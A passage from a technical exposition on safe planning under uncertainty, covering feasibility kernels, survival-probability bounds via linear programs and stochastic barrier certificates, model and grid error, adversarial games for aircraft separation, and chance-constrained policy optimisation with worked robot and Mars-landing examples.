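$$\eta(y,z',t \mid s,z) = \eta(y,t \mid s) \prod_i \rho_i(z_i' \mid z_i,t),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability that variable $i$ goes from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ in $t$ steps. The elapsed time is all that the variables share. With 80 states for each position, the honey badger's problem has 8,000 combined states on a map of 100 positions. The decomposition replaces them with separate tables for 100 positions, ten hydration levels and eight combinations of the yes-or-no facts.

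The theorem's general form, which covers resources that may run out, is wrong as printed when movement is random. It multiplies the probability that some first event happens at time $t$ by separate predictions of where the agent and the other variables will be at that time. Suppose an agent next to its goal reaches it at each step with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays put. The probability of finishing at the goal after one step is 0.5, but the printed formula gives 0.25, because it multiplies the 0.5 chance of an event by the 0.5 chance of being at the goal. It assigns another 0.25 to finishing at the starting place, where the agent cannot finish. The planner has to instead predict the end state given that the event has happened. For successful runs, it can multiply $\eta^{+}(y,t \mid s)$ by the probability that each resource lasts $t$ steps and ends at a given level, as in the battery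 example.

Even with small tables, the planner must still search for a good order of tasks, and the number of possible orders grows exponentially. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must repeat a three-stop taxi route ten times to earn \$10. With three choices at each stop, there are $3^{30}$ sequences, about 200 trillion. If the planner composes the route into a single additional action, it has four choices at each step but needs only ten steps, so there are $4^{10}$ sequences, about a million.

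### The grid-world demonstrations

Ringstrom and Schrater illustrate composition on a grid with forbidden squares and two goals, each of which the agent can complete at any of three squares. The intended move succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise the agent moves in one of the two neighbouring directions or stays where it is, each with a probability of 6.67%. They compute κ for both goals and map the squares where each attempt succeeds or violates a constraint. They then compose the two kernels to predict where and when the whole plan will finish.

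This example shows how a planner can find the risk of a two-part plan from stored kernels without simulating the plan. The planner uses exact transition probabilities, so the example does not test the effect of small errors in a model learned from data. It also does not compare the planner with another one. Position is the only variable, so the example does not test the decomposition theorem.

The honey badger's journey does involve other variables. The badger has to fetch a key before it picks up honey and flowers, because their smell would wake the bear that guards the key, and it has to drink on the way. Its intended moves succeed 95% of the time. The best sequence the search found completes the task with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7. The badger commits to this sequence at the start, so a plan that could react to events along the way might do better.

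### Does planning need rewards?

Ringstrom and Schrater present these results as a case against reward maximisation. A value function adds rewards and penalties into one total, which does not show which event produced it or when. For example, with a reward of 1 for completion and a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean certain completion after two steps or immediate completion with probability 0.81. A planner with a limited battery needs to distinguish these cases. It could recover the timing by simulating the reward-maximising policy forward, but it would then no longer need the value function.

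They also argue that nobody knows how to split the value function of a large problem with sparse rewards into local value functions that add up to the right total. In an earlier paper, *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2019) objected that rewarding an agent for completing timed subgoals in order requires a state that records which subgoals it has already achieved, which makes the state space prohibitively large. In a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 6* (2025), Ringstrom similarly called standard reinforcement learning insufficient for planning with many variables.

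The usual reply is that the probability of reaching a goal is itself an expected reward, as κ is for a single goal. Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024), in *J-P*, write it as one by adding a state with no further reward, which the agent enters after earning 1 at the target. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) makes the same connection and notes that the reward needs no discounting. For tasks with several stages, *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (2019) combines the system with an automaton that tracks progress, so that completing the task means reaching certain combined states. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (2026) encodes the probabilities of reaching several targets as separate rewards on an enlarged model.

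The same reply applies to η. If the state includes a clock, a reward of 1 for success in state $y$ after exactly $t$ steps has expected value $\eta^{+}(y,t \mid s)$. For the robot with the cart, a reward of 1 only for finishing after exactly three steps has expected value 0.094 from steady, as in the table. Rewards can express everything in the kernel, but this takes a separate reward for each state and time.

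The objection about the size of the state space is also weaker than it looks. The honey badger's full problem has the same large state space with or without rewards. Planning takes less computation because the problem's variables separate, and a planner that maximises reward could use the same structure. Ringstrom and Schrater themselves show how to compute an option's discounted value from its kernel, by weighting each end state and time by its reward. Their argument for storing η is therefore stronger than their argument for abandoning rewards. The kernel can be reused when the rewards change, whereas a value function must be recomputed.

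They also object that a reward function does not explain why anything is worth pursuing. They concede that the same question applies to goals, and propose to answer it with empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's choices can influence what it later observes. On this account, a key is valuable because it opens a door, which gives the agent more control over its future. This explains where the score comes from, but the agent still maximises a number when it chooses the plan with the highest expected gain in empowerment.

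Many practical tasks have both kinds of objective. A delivery, for example, has to be safe and should also have a low cost. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) minimises cost among policies that finish safely with probability at least a required $p$. From states where no policy can reach $p$, it prioritises raising the probability of success.

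## Bounding the probability when it cannot be computed exactly

When a problem has too many states for the exact recursion and does not separate into smaller ones, a designer can often still prove a lower or upper bound on the survival probability. Suppose a robot has to survive its shift with probability at least 0.95. A lower bound of 0.96 under its current policy is enough to show that the policy meets the requirement. If the designer instead proves an upper bound of 0.94 that holds for every policy, the requirement cannot be met.

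A lower bound on a policy's survival probability can certify that policy. An upper bound can rule it out, but ruling out every policy requires an upper bound on the best achievable survival probability.

### Turning the recursion into an inequality

Both kinds of bound rely on monotonicity, which means that higher values at the next step cannot produce lower values now. The same property made it possible to choose the safest action one step at a time in the recursion.

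Let $L_k(s)$ be a guess at the survival probability under a policy $\pi$. It is a valid lower bound if it satisfies the recursion with "at most" in place of "equals":

$$L_N(s) \le \mathbf{1}_K(s), \qquad L_k(s) \le \mathbf{1}_K(s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi_k(s))\, L_{k+1}(s').$$

The proof goes backward from the horizon. At time $N$, the guess is no higher than the true value. If this holds at time $k+1$, the average of the guesses is no higher than the average of the true values, so it also holds at time $k$.

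An upper bound $U$ on the best achievable survival has to satisfy the reverse inequality for every action, because the safest policy might use any of them:

$$U_N(s) \ge 1, \qquad U_k(s) \ge \sum_{s' \in K} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U_{k+1}(s') \quad \text{for all } s \in K \text{ and all } a.$$

For the robot on the platform, we can get such a bound by overestimating survival from the edge. With one step left, the best survival probability from the edge is 0.9, and more steps can only lower it, so we use 0.9 however many steps remain. Only the value for steady then needs updating, and after 100 steps it is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{99} \approx 0.937$. Therefore, no policy can keep the robot upright for 100 steps with probability 0.95. The bound is too loose to rule out a requirement of 0.92, even though the true maximum is 0.897.

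### Linear programs

Linear programming can find the lowest valid upper bound, because the inequalities for $U$ are linear in its values. The program minimises the sum of $U_k(s)$ over all times and safe states. For the robot over three steps, it has six unknowns and 12 inequalities. Schmid and Lygeros prove that its solution is the exact survival probability of the safest policy, apart from a negligible set of states when the state is continuous. They also prove that any values satisfying all the inequalities are at least as large as the true probabilities, so a solver that stops early still gives a valid bound if its current values satisfy them all. Reversing the inequalities and maximising the sum gives the survival probability under the worst policy.

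The linear program has little advantage over the recursion on small problems. It is useful on larger ones because the designer can restrict $U$ to a simple form. Kariotoglou, Summers and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate dynamic programming for stochastic reachability*, wrote the unknown function as a weighted sum of 100 bell-shaped functions, so the program had to find 100 weights per time step instead of a value for every state. They prove that the result still lies on or above the true function. But a continuous state gives infinitely many inequalities, and they could impose only a random sample of them.

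The test system had two state variables and two control variables, and it had to reach a small square within five steps without leaving a larger one. The error is relative to a calculation on a grid.

| Method | Time (minutes) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 748 | – |
| 500 sampled inequalities | 0.10 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 8.3% |
| 200,000 | 9.22 | 2.3% |

With 200,000 samples, the program was about 80 times as fast as the grid and nearly as accurate. However, Kariotoglou and colleagues point out that sampling removes the guarantee, because the function may fall below the true one wherever an unsampled inequality fails. For 100 weights, the sampling rule they cite requires about 21,000 samples to give 99% confidence that at most 1% of the inequalities fail, but it does not limit how badly they fail. The function is therefore a good approximation, but it cannot be used to prove that a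 requirement is out of reach.

### Stochastic barrier certificates

A stochastic barrier certificate bounds the failure probability with a single function of the state that need not change with time. The idea comes from stability theory. In *Finite time stochastic stability and the analysis of tracking systems*, Kushner (1966) bounded the probability that a chosen function of a random system's state exceeds a given level by a given time.

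The simplest version has no deadline. In a later introduction, *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (1974), Kushner compares the function's value, $B$, to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game. If $B$ is never negative and never rises on average, the probability that it ever reaches a level $\lambda$ is at most $B(\text{start})/\lambda$. For example, a gambler who starts with \$10 and cannot borrow has at most a 10% chance of ever holding \$100. If $B$ is at least 1 at every unsafe state, $B(\text{start})$ is an upper bound on the probability of ever failing.

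The tightness of the bound depends heavily on the choice of function. One of Kushner's examples is a control system whose deviation from its target is multiplied by a random factor at each measurement. The function can be any power of the deviation, as long as that power does not increase on average. For a system that starts at half the permitted deviation, the first power bounds the failure probability by 0.5 and the fourth power bounds it by 0.0625. Very high powers usually fail the condition because they give too much weight to rare large jumps.

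For the robot on the platform, no function that meets these conditions can give a bound below 1, since the robot eventually falls under every policy. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* notes more generally that requiring a function never to rise on average is demanding. The remedy is to limit the number of steps and let $B$ rise a little on average at each step. A function allowed to rise in this way is called a c-martingale. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, trace the approach to Kushner's book *Stochastic Stability and Control* (1967).

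For a number $c \ge 0$, the conditions are:

- $B(s) \ge 0$ in every state, and $B(s) \ge 1$ outside $K$.
- From every state in $K$, the expected value of $B$ at the next step is at most $B(s) + c$.

The probability of failure within $T$ steps is then at most

$$B(\text{start}) + cT.$$

The proof applies the same backward argument to the failure probability $W$. With no steps left, $W$ is 1 outside $K$ and 0 inside, so it is at most $B$. Suppose that $W$ is at most $B + cn$ with $n$ steps left. With $n+1$ steps left, the failure probability from a state $s$ in $K$ is the average of $W$ over the next states. This is at most the average of $B$ over those states, plus $cn$, which is at most $B(s) + c + cn$. Outside $K$, the bound holds because $W$ is 1 and $B$ is at least 1.

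For the robot that moves fast when steady and slow at the edge, let $B$ be 0 when it is steady, 0.1 at the edge and 1 when it has fallen. From steady, the expected next value is $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. From the edge it is $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.11$. Both are 0.01 above the current value, so $c = 0.01$. For "always slow", $B(\text{edge}) = 0.11$ and $c = 0.0011$ satisfy the conditions. From steady, the bounds are:

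| Policy | Steps | Bound on failure | True failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast when steady, slow at the edge | 3 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fast when steady, slow at the edge | 100 | 1 | 0.634 |
| Always slow | 100 | 0.11 | 0.103 |

The bound adds the same $c$ at every step, although a robot that has already fallen cannot have another first fall. This makes little difference if the robot survives most runs, as under "always slow". Under the faster policy, most runs end within 100 steps, and the bound becomes useless.

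### Tightening the barrier bound

We can correct most of this by treating $1 - B$ as a guess at the survival probability and limiting the fraction of it that each step may remove. For some $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the new condition for states in $K$ is

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, B(s') \le (1-\beta)\,B(s) + \beta,$$

and the probability of surviving $T$ steps is then at least $(1-\beta)^T\,(1 - B(\text{start}))$. For the faster policy, $B(\text{edge}) = 0.102$ and $\beta = 0.0102$ satisfy the condition. The bound on 100-step failure drops from 1 to 0.641, very close to the true 0.634.

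Chen and colleagues include this formula in their review of existing certificates and show that such certificates are bounds on the backward recursion. Their proof also shows that the older conditions on the parameters were stricter than necessary. Those conditions ensured that the bound stayed at or above 1 in unsafe states at every time step. In each unsafe state, the bound either steadily rises or steadily falls over time, so checking the first and last steps is enough, and this weaker condition allows more functions to qualify as certificates.

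The first test used a system that multiplies its state by a random number between −1.5 and 0.5 at each step. Starting from −0.9, the system leaves the interval from −1 to 1 within 50 steps with probability 0.2321. The new conditions gave tighter bounds on this probability than the c-martingale conditions. In the second test, a random walk over 20 steps, the new conditions worked for every parameter setting tried. The older methods worked for only some of those settings, where they gave the same bounds as the new conditions.

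Another improvement is to let the barrier change with time. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) compared fixed and time-varying barriers on systems with moving obstacles. Time-varying barriers certified higher survival probabilities on every system and horizon tested, and the certified values were close to the simulated ones. Fixed barriers usually needed a much more complicated formula to give a useful bound. The advantage of time-varying barriers is expected because the exact failure probability $W_k$ is itself a time-varying barrier with no slack.

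### Finding a barrier by computer

For three states we can find $B$ by hand. For continuous states, Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas (2007) showed in *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* that convex optimisation can find a suitable $B$ if polynomials describe the system. In a convex optimisation problem, any local optimum is also the best overall.

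The usual method is sum-of-squares programming. The designer chooses a degree, and the computer searches for a polynomial $B$ of that degree that satisfies the conditions at infinitely many states. It expresses each condition as a requirement that some polynomial is never negative, then writes that polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. The expected value of $B$ after a random disturbance depends only on averages of powers of the disturbance, which have simple formulas for uniform and normal noise.

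*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that a suitable polynomial exists for a class of continuous-time systems whenever the true survival probability exceeds the requirement by some margin. The noise must act in every direction at every state, and the boundary of the safe set must be sufficiently regular.

The polynomial may need a high degree. A polynomial of degree 14 has 15 coefficients with one state variable and 38,760 with six. In *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems*, Xue, Ong and colleagues (2025) reversed the barrier inequalities to obtain upper bounds on the probability of survival under a fixed policy. Their first example, which shows how slowly a bound can improve, is a random walk that starts at −0.9, moves by up to 1 in either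 direction at each step, and must stay at or below 0 for ten steps. In simulation, it survived with probability 0.4794.

| Degree of polynomial | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on survival | 0.9996 | 0.9990 | 0.8001 | 0.6846 | 0.5141 |

In the first example, the degree-8 bound gave almost no information about the probability. In a second example, a model of predator and prey populations over 50 steps, the degree-12 upper bound was 0.8202, compared with a simulated probability of 0.8141. An earlier method gave a bound of 0.9445 at the same degree.

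Upper bounds of this kind show how much a lower bound could still improve. If one certificate proves that the survival probability is at least 0.80 and another proves that it is at most 0.82, a better certificate can raise the lower bound by at most 0.02. If the upper bound is 0.99 instead, the policy may be much safer than the lower bound suggests.

Numerical errors also matter, because a certificate is valid only if its inequalities hold. In another example by Xue and colleagues, a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target fell from 0.9899 with a polynomial of degree 12 to 0.9804 with one of degree 18. A higher degree should never make the best bound worse, because it still allows every polynomial of lower degree, so the solver probably stopped short of the best solution. The bound is still valid if the polynomial it returned satisfies the conditions, but a designer should check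 them separately.

### Bounds for tasks with a goal

A cautious estimate of the cumulative feasibility function $\kappa$ should err low. The barrier bound on failure does not provide a lower bound on $\kappa$, because a robot that never falls may also never finish. Chen and colleagues therefore derive separate conditions for a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target safely by a deadline. Their function must be at most 1 in the target and at most 0 elsewhere, and its expected value must not decrease too quickly on the way to the target.

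This proof needs the deadline because it starts from the last step and works backward. Without a deadline, a function can satisfy the $\kappa$ recursion as an "at most" inequality and still be too high, like the false guarantee for the robot that can wait. Upper bounds are easier because they don't require a deadline. Any non-negative function that satisfies the recursion as an "at least" inequality for every action lies on or above the best $\kappa$.

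### Errors in the model

All of these bounds assume that the transition probabilities are correct. We can measure the error in those probabilities with total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. For finitely many next states, it is half the sum, over those states, of the absolute difference between the two models' probabilities.

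If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, the survival probability of any policy over $N$ steps changes by at most $N\varepsilon$. Each step adds at most $\varepsilon$, because the two models average the same survival values, all between 0 and 1, with slightly different weights. The errors from the next step are also averaged, which cannot enlarge them. The same bound holds for the safest policy's survival probability.

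With an error of 0.0001 per step, a calculated survival probability of 0.897 over 100 steps could mean a true probability as low as 0.887. In general, the bound cannot be much tighter, because if the model overlooks a 0.0001 chance of a fall at every step, the robot falls in almost 1% of the runs it would otherwise survive.

But the bound can be very pessimistic when the error is confined to a few states. Suppose a robot that always moves slowly falls from the edge with probability 0.11, instead of the 0.10 in the model, and returns to steady correspondingly less often. The error is 0.01, so the bound on the change over 100 steps is 1, which is uninformative because a probability can never change by more than 1. The actual survival probability falls only from 0.897 to 0.887, because the robot spends about one step in a hundred at the edge and the error therefore applies about once per run.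 A designer can account for this by multiplying each state's error by the expected number of visits to that state and adding up the results.

### Errors from a grid

Dividing a continuous state into cells also replaces the true system with a slightly different one. Abate, Katoen and colleagues, in *A two-step scheme for approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems*, prove that the error in the survival probability is at most

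$$N K \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest distance between two points in the same cell, and $K$ bounds how fast the survival probability can change with the state. The result applies to a fixed policy and requires the transition probabilities to vary smoothly with the state. A thermostat that switches abruptly at 20 °C would break this condition.

At each step, the calculation treats every state in a cell as if it were the cell's representative point. This adds an error of at most $K\delta$, and errors from later steps carry over without growing. The bound on the total error is therefore proportional to both the cell width and the horizon.

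The bound can require an extremely fine grid. One example is a single room with the same temperature range, disturbances and 60-step horizon as in the two-room example, but with heating that does not depend on the temperature. The formula of Abate and colleagues multiplies the steepest change in the probability density by the width of the safe range, which gives $K \approx 19$ per degree. Limiting the error to 0.01 would then require about 500,000 cells, each less than 0.00001 °C wide. Using total variation distance to compare the distributions that follow from two nearby temperatures gives $K \approx 1.7$ and about 45,000 cells. Either number is manageable for one room but not for several.

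If the computed survival probability is within 0.01 of the true value and the real system must survive with probability at least 0.95, the designer accepts only cells whose computed probability is at least 0.96. Every accepted state then meets the requirement. This rule accepts every state whose true survival probability is at least 0.97, but it may reject states whose true probability is between 0.95 and 0.97, even though they also meet the requirement.

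### Planning for the worst model

A designer who knows the range of possible models can build it into the recursion instead of subtracting an error at the end. Ding, Kamgarpour and colleagues, in *A Stochastic Games Framework for Verification and Control*, treat the problem as a game between a controller and an adversary. The controller picks an action $a$, the adversary sees it and picks a disturbance $d$, and chance then determines the next state:

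$$V_k(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s)\, \max_a \min_d \sum_{s'} P_d(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k+1}(s'), \qquad V_N(s) = \mathbf{1}_K(s).$$

If each $d$ stands for one possible model, $V_0$ is a survival probability that the controller can guarantee whichever model is correct. Unlike the worst-case Hamilton–Jacobi method, this approach still treats ordinary noise as random, so unbounded noise does not make every state count as unsafe.

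Suppose the robot's chance of falling when it moves slowly at the edge is between 0.08 and 0.12, and its chance of returning to steady adjusts so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The adversary always picks 0.12, and the guaranteed survival probability over 100 steps is 0.877. The general bound $N\varepsilon$ would be 2, since the models differ from the original by up to 0.02.

The guarantee can still be too conservative, because the adversary may pick a different model at every step. Even if the wind blows steadily from the left or the right for a whole trip, the recursion allows it to change direction whenever that does the most harm. The adversary also has the advantage of seeing the action first. Ding and colleagues chose this order partly because the controller then has an optimal deterministic policy. If both sides had to choose at the same time, the controller might need to randomise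 to avoid being predictable.

They applied the method to two aircraft that must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart for 2.5 minutes. The wind is random, but the other pilot's intentions are unknown, so the adversary controls the other aircraft. Every 15 seconds, each pilot chooses to fly straight, turn left or turn right. Under the computed policy, the first aircraft flies straight while the other is far away and starts to turn as the other comes closer. The calculation also gives the relative positions and headings from which the first pilot can keep the aircraft apart with a probability of more than 99%, whatever the other pilot does.

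The state has only three variables (the other aircraft's relative position in two directions and its relative heading), but the grid has about 715,000 points. Ding and colleagues had not yet proved that such grids converge to the right answer when there is an adversary. Their 99% therefore does not account for grid error, and an air traffic controller who relied on it would need to add a margin.

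## Training a policy under a limit on failure probability

The robot on the platform is safest when it always moves slowly, but it then covers the least ground. Most designers would accept some risk in exchange for speed, as long as the risk has a limit. They want the policy with the highest expected reward among those that fail with probability at most $\delta$, the failure limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_0^{\pi}(s_0) \ge 1-\delta.$$

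Control engineers call this requirement a joint chance constraint because it covers all the steps together. Space agencies already use such limits. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that before two Mars rovers entered the atmosphere, their operators checked that the probability of a safe landing was at least 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity.

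*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (Wang and Gros, 2022) contrasts a limit on the probability of any violation during the whole mission with a stage-wise constraint, which limits the probability of a violation at each step separately. Even when a stage-wise limit is small, the probability of a violation at some point in the mission can be large. For example, if a room is too cold with probability 1% at each of 100 steps, independently, it stays warm throughout with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$.

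### The "still safe" flag

An ordinary CMDP cost depends only on the current state and action, but here a step outside $K$ matters only if the system has not left $K$ before. Suppose a heated room got too cold an hour ago and is now back in range. The run already counts as a failure, so a controller that saves energy where it can has no further reason to keep the room warm. It would still have a reason if the room were at the same temperature with no earlier violation. A policy that depends only on the temperature and the time must treat both cases the same way. Memory can therefore help once there is also a reward, although it gave no advantage when safety was the only aim.

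Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, solve this by adding a "still safe" flag $b$ to the state:

$$b_0 = \mathbf{1}_K(s_0), \qquad b_{t+1} = b_t\,\mathbf{1}_K(s_{t+1}).$$

The flag starts at 1 if the system starts in $K$, and it drops permanently to 0 at the first violation. Its expected final value is therefore the survival probability, $V_0^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[b_N]$. The flag also lets the designer assign a cost to the first exit only, which turns the problem into an ordinary undiscounted CMDP with a cost limit of $\delta$ and at most twice as many states. The robot needs no flag because it never gets up after a fall, so its state already records the failure. An earlier exact solution by Wang and Gros added a whole function to the state, which makes computation much harder.

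The same idea works for tasks with a goal. *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2024) uses a three-valued flag ("failed", "still safe" or "target reached") to require a minimum reach-avoid probability.

The constraint doesn't count violations after the first, so once the flag is 0, an exactly optimal policy maximizes reward alone. The heating controller, for example, may let the room freeze for the rest of the night. A designer who also cares about later violations has to add a penalty for them.

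### Limiting the expected number of violations

Designers can avoid the flag by limiting the expected number of steps in violation to $\delta$, which any CMDP method can do. This expected number is the sum of the violation probabilities at each step. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the failure probability $W$ is also at most $\delta$.

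However, the constraint may reject policies that are safe enough. Suppose one policy has a single violation in 10% of its episodes and another has ten violations in 1% of its episodes. Both have an expected count of 0.1, but their failure probabilities are 0.10 and 0.01. A limit of $\delta = 0.05$ on the expected count excludes both policies, although the second policy's failure probability is well below $\delta$. The gap between expected count and failure probability is largest when failures last. Over 100 steps under "always slow", the robot falls with probability 0.103 but spends an average of 5.2 steps on the ground.

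Ono and colleagues argue that the slack is usually small. If violations at different steps are independent, the slack is on the order of $\delta^2$, or about 0.0001 for a limit of 1%. They tested this with a vehicle that had 50 steps to cross a 100-by-100 grid with obstacles. For each failure limit, they computed the expected number of violations and simulated 10,000 runs.

| Failure limit | Expected violations | Simulated failure rate |
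|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 8.05% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.81% |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.06% |

The difference between the last two columns is mostly the slack from Boole's inequality, and it is modest here. The bottom row is less certain, because a rate of 0.06% corresponds to only about six failures. The slack is larger when violations cluster, because the inequality adds up the probability of a violation at every step. It would be larger for a room that stays cold after its heater breaks than for a vehicle that briefly clips the corner of an obstacle.

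### Putting a price on failure

Whether the designer uses the flag or the count, the constraint can be replaced by a price. The Lagrange-multiplier method adds a bonus $\lambda \ge 0$ for surviving and then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} r(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\, b_N\Big].$$

For a fixed $\lambda$ this is an unconstrained MDP, so a single backward recursion solves it. A higher $\lambda$ never makes the best policy less safe. The program can therefore search for the lowest $\lambda$ that gives a survival probability of at least $1-\delta$, for example by bisection.

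Suppose the robot earns one point for each fast step and starts steady, with three steps to go. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to about 100, three policies are optimal in turn:

| Policy | Survival probability | Expected fast steps | Optimal for $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0.937 | 2.97 | up to 3.5 |
| Slow at the edge, except on the last step | 0.960 | 2.89 | 3.5 to 5 |
| Fast when steady, slow at the edge | 0.980 | 2.79 | 5 to about 100 |

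The switch at a penalty of 5 comes from the last step. At the edge, moving fast earns one point and raises the chance of a fall from 0.1 to 0.3, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a fall is less than $1/0.2 = 5$ points. When the penalty is above about 100, the robot starts to move slowly even when it is steady.

Ono and colleagues applied the method to a simulated Mars landing, with a constraint on the expected count. The map covered 2 by 2 kilometres at a resolution of one metre, which gives four million states at each of the three stages where the lander can correct its course. They minimised the distance a rover would later have to drive to its science targets. With randomly placed targets, the search needed 16 values of $\lambda$ on average and took about three minutes.

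With a failure limit of 1%, the best plan was to aim for a landing near one target, with an expected drive of 637.8 metres. Tightening the limit to 0.1% moved the aim near another target with fewer rocks around it and raised the expected drive to 644.8 metres. The stricter plan had an expected failure count of 0.016%, far below the limit. No $\lambda$ gave exactly 0.1%, because the best plan switches from one landing site to the other at a certain value.

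A policy that only has to meet a limit on failure probability can have a much lower cost than the safest policy. Schmid and colleagues (2024) simulated a small vehicle that had to stay out of unsafe areas for 15 steps, with a cost for movement. The safest policy survived with probability 96.4% at a cost of 11.43. When the required survival probability was 90%, the cost fell to 2.17. These numbers are for a coarse grid of 11 by 11 positions. On the continuous system, the policy for the 90% requirement survived in only 86% of simulated runs, so the grid error alone was enough to break the guarantee.

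With a fixed penalty for violations, the optimal policy may also choose an action that will probably cause a violation when every safe action gives up a lot of reward. Schmid and colleagues warned in 2023 that optimal policies can be "controversial" in this way. If the penalty is 5, for instance, an action that earns more than five extra points in total is worth taking even if it makes a fall certain. The overall limit still holds because the policy offsets these cases with safer actions in situations where they give up little reward.

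### Tossing a coin between policies

The jump in the Mars example is a general problem, and randomising can solve it. Suppose the robot must survive three steps with probability 0.96, and the designer considers only policies that ignore the clock. "Fast when steady, slow at the edge" survives with probability 0.980, which is more than necessary, and "always fast" survives with 0.937, which is too little. The designer can let the robot choose between them at random before it starts. It should choose the safer policy with probability

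$$p = \frac{(1-\delta) - v_{\text{low}}}{v_{\text{high}} - v_{\text{low}}} = \frac{0.96 - 0.937}{0.980 - 0.937} \approx 0.535,$$

where $v_{\text{high}}$ and $v_{\text{low}}$ are the two survival probabilities. The overall survival probability is then exactly 0.96, and the expected number of fast steps rises from 2.79 to 2.87.

In this case, a policy that depends on the time does not need to randomize. The middle policy in the table, which moves fast at the edge only on the last step, also survives with probability 0.96 and takes 2.89 fast steps on average. But if the required survival probability is 0.97, randomizing helps even when policies can depend on the time. The best deterministic policy survives with probability 0.980 and averages 2.79 fast steps, while choosing between that policy and the middle one by a fair coin flip gives 0.97 and 2.84. Schmid and colleagues prove that a mixture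 of two deterministic policies is always enough, provided that each can depend on the state, the time and the flag.

The objection to such a mixture is that its guarantee holds only before the coin toss. In the example with 0.535, almost half of all runs use a policy that survives with probability 0.937, although the designer promised 0.96. This mattered little for the vehicle that had to survive with probability 90%, because the two policies survived with probabilities of 90.01% and 89.98%. It mattered more when Schmid and colleagues required the vehicle to reach a target with probability 60%. One policy succeeded with probability 68.8% and the other with only 52.8%, and the mixture used the weaker one more than half the time.

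A chance constraint averages over the coin flip just as it averages over gusts of wind and slippery patches. This is reasonable for a company that runs a thousand robots, since it can expect the same number of falls with or without the coin. But a person who has to stand under a robot after the coin has landed on "always fast" faces a higher risk than the average.

The robot can also toss the coin during the run, because any mixture chosen at the start has an equivalent policy that randomises later, with the same reward and survival probability. For the requirement of 0.97, the two policies in the mixture differ only in what the robot does at the edge with one step left. If it tosses the coin only then, 90% of runs need no coin toss, and no run commits to a riskier policy in advance. The other 10% still involve a gamble that the designer could have avoided.

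The simplest solution is to always use the safer of the two policies. The robot then takes 0.05 fewer fast steps on average than with the coin toss. In the Mars example, a coin toss between landing sites could have saved at most about 7 metres of driving, because the plan with a 1% limit saved no more than that. Where a failure could hurt someone, such small gains hardly justify a weaker guarantee. The difference was larger for the vehicle that had to reach a target, where the safer policy had a cost of 14.82 and the mixture 12.56.

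Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2023), in *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning*, look from the outset for a deterministic policy that maximises the reward and meets the probability limit from every state. They show that a straightforward learning method can be unstable. They derive a stable version, but it only partly meets their requirements and produces overly cautious policies, so they relax it with a heuristic.

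Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, consider a related constraint, in which the total discounted cost of a run must stay below a threshold with high probability. They add the remaining cost allowance to the state, since a yes-or-no flag is not enough to track this constraint. They round the allowance down and each cost up, so rounding can overstate the violation probability but not understate it. Their method estimates the transition probabilities from samples, then runs a backward recursion that always uses the worst probabilities consistent with the data. This gives an upper bound on the violation probability, and the same samples can be used for every deterministic policy in the class. With high probability, the method returns a deterministic policy that meets the limit and earns nearly as much as the best policy that meets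 it with a margin. However, Lu and Yi assume a planner that can find the best certified policy, and they do not claim that such a planner runs in reasonable time.

### Learning from trial runs

All the calculations for the robot and the Mars lander used a known model. Without one, a program has to improve the policy by trial and error. The policy is then usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training requires the gradient of the survival probability, meaning the direction in which small changes to $\theta$ raise it fastest. This gradient has an exact formula:

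$$\nabla_{\theta} V_0 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,b_N \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \nabla_{\theta} \log \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The program makes all the actions of a safe run more likely and ignores failed runs. The average over many runs is correct, but a single run gives little information about which actions mattered. If the robot falls at step 90, the 89 actions before the mistake get no credit either. Chen and Paternain (2024) report in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting noise slows learning in long tasks and sometimes prevents it altogether.

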